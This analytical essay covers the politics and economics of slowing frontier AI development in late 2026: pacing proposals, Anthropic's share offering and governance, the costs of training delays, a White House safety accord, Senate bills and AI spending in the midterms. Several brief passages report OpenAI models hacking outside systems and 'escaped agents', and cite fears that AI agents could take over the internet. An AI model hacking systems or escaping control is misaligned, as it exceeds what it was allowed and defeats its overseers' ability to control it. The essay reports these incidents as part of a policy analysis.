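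Suppose that ten people advise on whether to release a model and four of them want to wait. If two of the four resign in protest and nobody replaces them, the cautious share falls from 40 per cent to 25. The resignations then promote restraint only if they achieve more, for example by alarming legislators or putting off recruits, than the two could have achieved by staying. Coxon's post may well have done that. The hundredth such post would get far fewer readers, but its author's departure would still leave one less sceptic inside the company.

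Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for researchers who build capabilities and for safety staff whom managers ignore, and much weaker for people who can stop a training run. OpenAI's August rules gave the job of stopping runs to its safety, security and research teams. If the most worried members of those teams leave, the people who answer the next alert may be quicker to call it a false alarm.

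### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He linked to the July statement and used its title as the name of his goal, so the statement is a more plausible influence than Coxon's resignation four days earlier. The resignation is unlikely to have prompted the piece, since Amodei was also announcing a new company commitment.

He had objected to the 2023 pause proposals on practical grounds, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" By September 2026 he had two reasons to think differently. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's July incident had also convinced him that more capable models with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

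He refused to treat the incident as one company's failure. Similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if it had been responsible for the worst of them. He also wrote that commercial incentives could make the risks more acute by starting a race to the bottom. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

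1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
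3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic adopted the first step, outside evaluation, on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Outside evaluators would address the main weakness of OpenAI's pauses, which was that nobody independent could confirm the repairs before training resumed. But the step does not slow development by itself, because Amodei described evaluators who verify and report, and did not give them the power to stop a training run.

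The slowdown comes in the second and third steps, which depend on other people. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its promise to stop alone, and it addresses the pressures that usually end a pause. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. In Putnam's terms, he was trying to widen the win-set at home by asking investors and security hawks to give up as little as possible. The drawback is that nobody has to slow down until the others agree.

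Since Amodei's plan did not include a halt to training, OpenAI's pause later that month was, for 11 days, stricter than anything in it.

### Support from Altman, and a question about money

Altman backed Amodei's call, an unusual agreement between the heads of two fierce competitors. TechSpot reported that his support had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if both companies wanted it for safety. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty when he wrote that coordination would need government support. Until the government provides that support, each company has a defensible reason not to act jointly, even if its chief executive favors a slowdown.

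Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. The suspicion is reasonable because developers pay for training long before a model earns anything, and they can keep earning from models already on sale. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each could spend less on its next model without losing customers to the others.

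A financial benefit isn't evidence of a financial motive, however. Showing a motive would require budgets that fell after the slowdown, cancelled orders for computing power, or a record of finance managers proposing slower development before the safety incidents. OpenAI's public figures are evidence against one, at least in the short run, because its safeguards delayed research and used extra computing power. The most likely saving is from holding back the largest reinforcement learning run, which might postpone a large expense. But if OpenAI had already committed to paying for the computers, it would save money only by finding another use for them.

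The two men's support for pacing also does little to separate the explanations. An executive who wanted to protect profits would favour a joint slowdown but resist slowing down alone, and so would one who feared that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. OpenAI's own pauses are more informative. It stopped while its rivals continued, which is hard to explain as a way of sharing the cost, though the pauses were short enough that OpenAI probably lost little by acting alone.

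## Investors, revenue and Anthropic's share offering, September to November 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for slower progress, Reuters cited three unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's Astra (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors had begun to question whether it was still the leading supplier of AI tools to businesses. The report is more direct evidence of commercial pressure for speed than anything known about OpenAI's two pauses. But Anthropic was not holding anything back at the time, so the pressure was to release a model rather than restart one.

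### Two weeks of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. By mid-September it made up about 13 per cent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in more than two and a half years. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was also looking to reduce its use of Anthropic's models.

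The figures from Ramp and OpenRouter probably exaggerate the damage to Anthropic. Ramp's compare only two models, and Anthropic sells several. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its users are probably among the first to move. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Some investors told Reuters that Astra was no great threat, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

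One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as it deliberated. A release would not have broken any promise, since Amodei had not offered to hold back Anthropic's next model unilaterally. But it was awkward for him that, without an agreement between the companies, two good weeks for a competitor were enough to make Anthropic discuss a faster release when it wanted a slowdown.

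Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about seven weeks after the Reuters story and one day before it began marketing its shares. The company may have wanted a stronger product to show investors, or the models may have been ready by then. It is unclear whether either model was the one under discussion in September.

### Why waiting is expensive for a growing company

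Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at $1.5 trillion in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so the November valuation was about 22 times annualized revenue. Investors presumably expected much higher sales later. Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to The Straits Times. If a delay makes investors doubt that growth, the company's market value can fall by far more than the sales it loses.

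Shareholders have much more to fear from a delay that lets a rival take customers permanently than from one that only postpones profits. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late and investors discounted them at 10 per cent a year (an invented rate), the company's value would fall by about 1.2 per cent (0.10 × 6/52), or $17 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's shares lost roughly $150 billion of value on 20 November alone, their second day of trading.

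The updated S-1 that Anthropic filed on 2 November also listed about $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About $121.3 billion of this was for Google's cloud service. The contracts run for up to two decades, but AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to incur nearly half the total by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's current revenue.

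About $213.8 billion of this money is in agreements that Anthropic or the other party can still end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $680 billion or so is firmly committed, which is enough to give every manager a reason to want rapid growth.

Customers can put pressure on Anthropic without making demands, because they can reduce their spending or leave. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as they had a year earlier. Much of the growth came from heavier use, which customers can probably cut as quickly as they raised it. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the past year, so losing a few of them would visibly affect the company's accounts.

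Employees who own shares have the same interest in a high price as other shareholders. Anthropic took a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations, which suggests that some plan to give a lot away. Employees who intend to donate their shares, even to AI safety, also gain when the price rises.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and, since November, has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Another chip company, AMD, had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. If Anthropic slowed that deployment, it would wait longer for the money, even if nobody at AMD objected to a pause. The effect is limited, though, because chips that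 serve customers presumably also count as deployed. Zinner notes that suppliers having such rights is not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover, as Nolan reported.

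An uninsured disaster could wipe out shareholders' investment, which gives them a financial reason to want caution. But they can't lose more than they invested, while everyone else could lose much more, so a shareholder who cares only about money will accept more risk than the public should.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The news reporters were struck by how much it had disclosed. Both judgements can be right, because the reporters were comparing the S-1 with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

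According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic repeated Amodei's September position that it would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Prospective shareholders therefore had little reason to expect Anthropic to hold back for long on its own.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also presented recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan, and told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. In September, Amodei had given the same process as a main reason to slow down. The two statements are compatible if the whole industry slows together, because then no rival gets there first, but otherwise the company was raising money for the work that its chief executive considered most dangerous.

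On 2 November, Anthropic added to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. The definition sounds very similar to the February policy's test for a "highly capable" model. If they are the same, Anthropic's remaining promise to delay could soon apply for the first time, though it still would not apply when a close rival has weak safeguards.

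Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the interests its directors have to balance:

- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the company's public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

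These duties let directors defend a costly hold as part of their job, but don't require them to order one. Directors could also argue that humanity benefits most if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful companies, and the S-1 includes no weighting that would settle the argument.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic has five classes of share and offered only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This structure separates ownership from control almost completely.

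| Class | Holders | Share of profits? | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Yes | Almost none |
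| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Ordinary shareholders choose three of the seven directors in a general vote, but the founders can win that vote on their own. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, described the arrangement as insulating the leaders from market forces. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but both hold class N shares. If the founders want a pause, shareholders who oppose it can complain or sell their shares, but they can't vote to end it.

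The Trust has less power than four of the seven board seats would normally give it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in early October that one of those four seats was empty, so the other six directors could split three against three, leaving the chief executive with the deciding vote. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks its trustees look more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The trustees appoint their own successors, so shareholders cannot change the Trust by replacing its members.

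If the Trust's directors wanted to stop a training run and Amodei wanted to continue, they could outvote the other three directors, provided all four of their seats were filled. The founders might then ask the employees for help, and the outcome would depend on how many agreed. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some matters, and they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They could also use both powers to push for restraint.

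### The sale itself

The offering went ahead in a poor market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described how talk of Anthropic's valuation fell from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion. Anthropic (2026) began marketing the shares on 10 November at $70 to $78 per share, which implied a value of up to $1.4 trillion. On 18 November it set the price at $83, above that range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It also sold more shares than planned.

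The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. They closed just over $97, while the main American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 20 November, Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91.

The sale closed that day, and Anthropic is now a listed company. Anthropic (2026) put the public offering at $93.5 billion and a simultaneous private sale at $26.0 billion. The private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All bought shares without general voting rights. After fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion.

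Investors therefore eagerly bought shares in a company that had warned them about human extinction and whose chief executive had called for slower progress. But Anthropic had also told them that it wouldn't slow down alone, and they may have bought because they believed it, so their demand doesn't show that shareholders accept restraint. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. Some may have done so, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same sales.

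A private company that spends heavily has to satisfy the people who will fund its next round, but Anthropic has just raised enough to avoid asking for some time. Google's purchase also replaced $10 billion of financing that Anthropic could have drawn only under certain conditions. For at least the next year or so, lenders and investors will have less influence over the company through withholding money. Pressure will come instead from the daily share price and quarterly sales reports, which both managers and employees will see.

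### What a six-week delay could cost

The revenue lost to a delay is fairly easy to estimate if the delay only postpones growth. Let $R(s)$ be annualised revenue at time $s$, measured in years. Suppose a delay of length $t$ freezes revenue at its starting level, $R(0)$, after which growth resumes at its old pace and never catches up. From then on, the company always earns what it would have earned $t$ earlier. By a later date $T$, it has missed the final stretch of the original growth path and has had an extra stretch at the starting level instead:

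$$\text{revenue lost} = \int_{T-t}^{T} R(s)\,ds - t\,R(0) \;\le\; t\,\bigl[R(T)-R(0)\bigr].$$

The inequality holds if revenue would otherwise have kept rising, because revenue during the missed period then never exceeds $R(T)$. So the loss is at most the length of the delay times the expected rise in annualised revenue.

If Anthropic expects a rise of $48 billion over six months, a six-week delay costs it at most 48 × 6/52, or about $5.5 billion. The rise between the first and third quarters of 2026 was almost exactly $48 billion. The third-quarter accounts allow two newer estimates, one assuming that revenue keeps rising by the same dollar amount each quarter and the other assuming the same percentage.

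| Basis for the next six months | Rise in annualised revenue | Most that a six-week delay could cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A repeat of the rise from the first to the third quarter | About $48bn | $5.5bn |
| Two more rises as large as the one from the second to the third quarter | $43bn | $5.0bn |
| Two more quarters of 47% growth | $78bn | $9.0bn |

The first two figures are probably closer. Growth had already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth, so the highest figure can't be ruled out.

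The estimate is too high in one respect, because it assumes the delay stops all growth. A company that delays one model still sells its others, signs new customers and may release something else in the meantime. A delay to training also affects sales only from the date the new model would have been ready, which may be months later.

The estimate doesn't include customers who switch to a rival. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue went to a rival for six months, that would add about $1.7 billion to the loss. The total also grows over time because Anthropic stays six weeks behind. If its annualised revenue reached $195 billion by the middle of 2028, the limit would be about $15 billion.

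Anthropic could afford any of these losses. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The proceeds of the share sale bring the total to about $264 billion, not counting what it has spent since. Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the year from 30 September at $70.7 billion, which would leave about $193 billion even if no customer paid. The highest six-month estimate in the table is less than 5 per cent of that amount.

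A six-week delay to one training run would therefore not threaten Anthropic's survival, and any manager who claimed otherwise should have to show which customers they expected to lose. A year's delay, however, could cost Anthropic up to about $127 billion by mid-2028, by the same method and with annualised revenue rising to $195 billion. The assumption that existing customers would wait is also hard to believe over a year.

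### The computers can do other work

A company that pauses a training run can still use most of the same computers to answer customers' requests, run smaller experiments or do safety research. Oil companies, by contrast, had little use for their idle rigs during the 2010 drilling moratorium.

Anthropic particularly needed spare computers in the autumn of 2026. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This spending was the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Computers freed from a training run could have replaced some of the rented ones. Six weeks of rentals cost about $2.3 billion at the third-quarter rate, so the savings could have offset a good part of a $5 billion loss of revenue.

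It would probably not save the full amount. Some short-term contracts may last longer than six weeks, and the freed computers may be in the wrong place or have the wrong connections for customers' work. Companies usually train large models on machines joined by very fast links, and using those machines to answer ordinary requests is expensive. But most of the hardware would still earn some revenue.

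A pause in pretraining alone, such as the six-week delay that Anthropic later announced, may do little for safety, because the developer can use the freed machines for other capabilities research.

A full halt to capabilities work would free many more computers than Anthropic needs to replace its rentals, and it would have to find customers for the rest, probably by lowering prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve most computing power for customers would raise the same difficulty, though the public would at least get cheap AI if every company had to do it.

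### Investors who want less spending

Reuters reported in September that some of Anthropic's internal discussions were about how to balance spending on new models with profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors pay more attention to when profits would arrive. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so investors in a company that expects most of its profits years from now want some of them sooner. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but only $46 at 8 per cent.

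Competition from cheap models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, has a similar effect. If customers can get nearly the same service for much less a few months later, a developer has less time to recover the cost of an expensive training run. A finance director might prefer to train the next model later, or to make the current one cheaper to run. Either choice can slow the frontier for reasons unrelated to safety.

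People who want restraint cannot rely on such pressure, because it would disappear if rates fell or if a new model proved very profitable, whatever the state of safety research. Investors who want profits might also cut work that brings in no revenue, including safety teams and the monitoring that uses so much of OpenAI's computing power.

On 12 September, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 and said that concerns about AI safety made it an ill-advised time to do so. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, thought OpenAI would probably list in 2027.

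The decision should make it easier for OpenAI to pause again, because it keeps the company away from public shareholders while it deals with escaped agents and halted training. But OpenAI may also have had simpler motives. An S-1 would have required it to describe those incidents while its safeguards were still failing. Barmann wrote in November that the delay was looking wiser by the day because of the market. Altman may have meant what he said and still have welcomed these other advantages. The decision only postpones pressure from public shareholders, and OpenAI still faces pressure from the private investors it needs.

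### More training or more sales?

In the autumn of 2026, investors mainly wanted Anthropic to increase sales, keep its business customers, use the computers it had promised to pay for and make a profit soon. For a few months at least, it could do all of this with the models it already had. Some customer complaints were not about capability. Mowshowitz mentions problems with Fable's data retention rules, which a company can fix without training a model.

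Anthropic's suppliers are in a similar position. Nvidia and Broadcom earn more when Anthropic uses more chips, whether the chips train a new model or serve an old one. They would lose heavily if Anthropic cancelled orders, so they have good reason to oppose a long halt that shrinks demand, but much less reason to care about a six-week one.

The wish to beat Astra is different because it leads fairly directly to more training. Investors who doubted Anthropic in September were comparing its models with a better-received rival, and a discount can only partly make up the difference. Several of them expected the lead to alternate as each company released a new generation of models. On that view, a company can skip one generation without much harm, but it can't stop releasing new ones. The computing contracts create the same pressure over several years, because Anthropic is unlikely to reach $100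 billion or $200 billion in annual sales by selling today's models while its rivals improve theirs.

Recursive self-improvement creates the strongest demand for training, and Anthropic's managers encouraged that demand by telling prospective shareholders that the company would fall behind without it. People who bought shares on that basis can't vote Amodei out if he later decides to wait, but they can fairly say that he has changed the plan. Before October he would have had to explain such a decision mainly to his board, his staff and a limited number of private investors, but now he would also have to explain it to everyone who bought shares at $83.

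## The White House, Congress and the 2026 elections

Shareholders can do little to change Anthropic's pace, but the government could speed up or slow down every American developer at once. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six technology companies. The same day, one senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. On 3 November, voters gave the Democrats control of Congress.

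### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk) and Anthropic (Amodei), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord refers to "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" that day, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

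1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

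The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that putting these steps into law might eventually make sense. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. If a company ignored its auditor, only its own directors would have a duty to object.

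None of the four layers limits the pace of development. A company could satisfy all of them and start a much larger training run the next day. The promise to fix problems promptly comes closest, since a difficult repair might delay a project, but the companies did not agree to stop work during repairs.

Earlier that month, Amodei had called for outside evaluators, common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The accord included outside evaluators and a mild version of common standards, but no limits on the rate of progress. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

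OpenAI's situation that week shows how little the accord changed in the short run. Brockman signed it while the company's most capable models were still on hold after the September incident, and training restarted two days later, before any outsider had confirmed the repairs. The kind of auditor he had just promised could have done that. Basu also noted a *New York Times* report, published that same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss warnings from the accord's second layer, a team inside the company.

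### More data centres and no deal with China

At the same event Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. When a reporter asked whether this might hurt Republicans in November, he replied that the companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they built, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). More data centres make bigger training runs possible, though not mandatory, and a company that is paying for computers needs to use them profitably.

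Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI mainly as a security matter. Security concerns need not always favour speed, since in June his administration had taken two Anthropic models off the market on security grounds.

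Trump was firmer about China. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his administration was pressing China that same month for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, so he did not oppose mutual inspection in principle.

Congress can restrict American developers, but negotiating a matching restriction with China is the president's job. Until he or a successor tries, a limit passed by Congress would bind only the American side. Security hawks' strongest argument is against one-sided limits like this, and in 1961 the public disliked a one-sided halt to nuclear testing much more than a mutual one.

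### One objection is enough

Several senators, not only Democrats, had wanted to go further than the accord. With little time left before the campaign, some of them asked the Senate to pass their bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Position by the end of September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy, Republican | Provide a "kill switch" for AI | Rand Paul, Republican, objected |
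| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Mark Warner, Democrat | Make safety reviews compulsory | Ted Cruz, Republican, objected |
| Negotiators' draft | Members of both parties | Give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | No agreement |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Regulate AI | Sponsors had asked for a vote |

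Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in mid-September. He cited the risks of such a law and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an article that takes Paul's side. Warner made his request on 29 September, and his office named Cruz as the objector (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Cruz may have been protecting his own bill, opposing regulation, or both. He chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Warner's bill would have overtaken it. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. The negotiators' draft, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also have overridden state AI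 laws, which Cruz had been trying to do since 2025.

A failed request of this kind is weak evidence of what the Senate wants, because one senator can block a bill that the other 99 favour. The election calendar was probably a bigger obstacle than either objector. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that the chance to act before the vote had essentially gone, and Warner expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after 3 November. Elections can therefore help people who want rapid AI development even if nobody campaigns for it, because companies can carry on as before while legislators are away campaigning and no legal limit exists.

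### Two networks with money from AI

The AI companies' executives and investors gave money to both sides in the election, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
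| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Significant backing from Anthropic; $1 million from Amodei |
| Biggest primary race | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in New York | About $15 million for Bores |
| Result | Bores lost | Bores lost |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections.

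AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks put $50.7 million of it into the primaries. Sledge counts $21.3 million of that on Bores's race alone, and Stan's figures add up to slightly more. Bores was a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, so Leading the Future had an obvious reason to make an example of him and show other politicians that backing a safety law might hurt their careers.

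Bores finished second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but another won, which limited the result's value to Leading the Future. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on the race and still lost, so neither side could claim to know how to win a seat through spending.

The spending changed after June. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that just 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. That is probably part of the explanation, but a network that wants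 friends in both parties also gains little by opposing a candidate who might win a close race.

Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive seat. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

### Reading the results

The results don't quite support Public First's claim that the elections were a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Stan cited a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been choosing between light and strict AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A swing against the president's party explains the pattern more simply.

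Some widely quoted totals also combine cryptocurrency and AI spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' committees together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, which also accounted for most of the largest losses, including $64 million spent opposing the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race.

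Success rates can mislead in the other direction. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future resembles, won 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that they won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A similar success rate for the AI networks would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the winners needed the help.

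Money spent in safe seats doesn't change who wins, but it isn't wasted, because the winners know who supported them and will be in Congress when it takes up an AI bill. White also argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it, which the defeats have reduced. The same is presumably true of Leading the Future. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

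### Worry about AI, and worry about bills

In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report, gave no sample size and only paraphrased the questions.

The poll also came at an unusual moment, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a few days after Amodei's call for slower progress. As reported, the question about slowing down didn't mention China or any drawbacks. Support might well be higher for a slowdown that China joined than for one it didn't. The 55 per cent figure is therefore a fair sign that slowing AI isn't unpopular, but a poor guide to how many people would defend a particular law.

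People can also worry about AI without voting on it, just as Minnesotans in 1961 had views on nuclear tests but rarely put them first. Reuters/Ipsos did not ask respondents to rank AI against other issues, and the cost of living was certainly a major one. An AP-NORC poll published on 1 October found that only 17 per cent of American adults approved of how Trump was handling it. That low approval alone could explain many Republican defeats. AI safety, as Amodei or Coxon uses the term, was probably not among most voters' main concerns.

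Data centres were a different matter, because people who live near a planned site worry that its demand for electricity will raise their bills. On 3 November voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats win key races. The ballot measures somewhat overstate national opposition, since opponents are most likely to force a vote where they already have support, but 40 out of 41 is far too lopsided for that to be the only explanation.

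This opposition could slow scaling, but not in a way a safety researcher would choose. A town that refuses a data centre blocks computers for serving customers and running safety experiments as well as for training new models, and the developer may build elsewhere. At best, enough refusals make computing power scarcer and more expensive for everyone, which slows careful and careless companies equally.

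### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and which witnesses to summon. Cruz will no longer set the Commerce Committee's agenda, although he can still object to unanimous consent requests. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported at the end of November that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building.

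A majority is not enough to pass most of these bills. Opponents can usually hold up a bill in the Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so the Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Hawley and Kennedy show that some are open to doing so, but a senator who sponsors his own AI bill may still hesitate to defy a president of his party over someone else's.

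Trump has given little indication that he would sign a limit on AI development. On the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" AI, and he has pushed back on calls for new safety rules. Congress could try to get around a reluctant president by putting the limit in a spending act, as it did with nuclear tests in 1992. Trump might still refuse to sign and blame Congress for the unfunded agencies. The first President Bush signed the 1992 act, but he had less to lose because America's main rival had already stopped testing.

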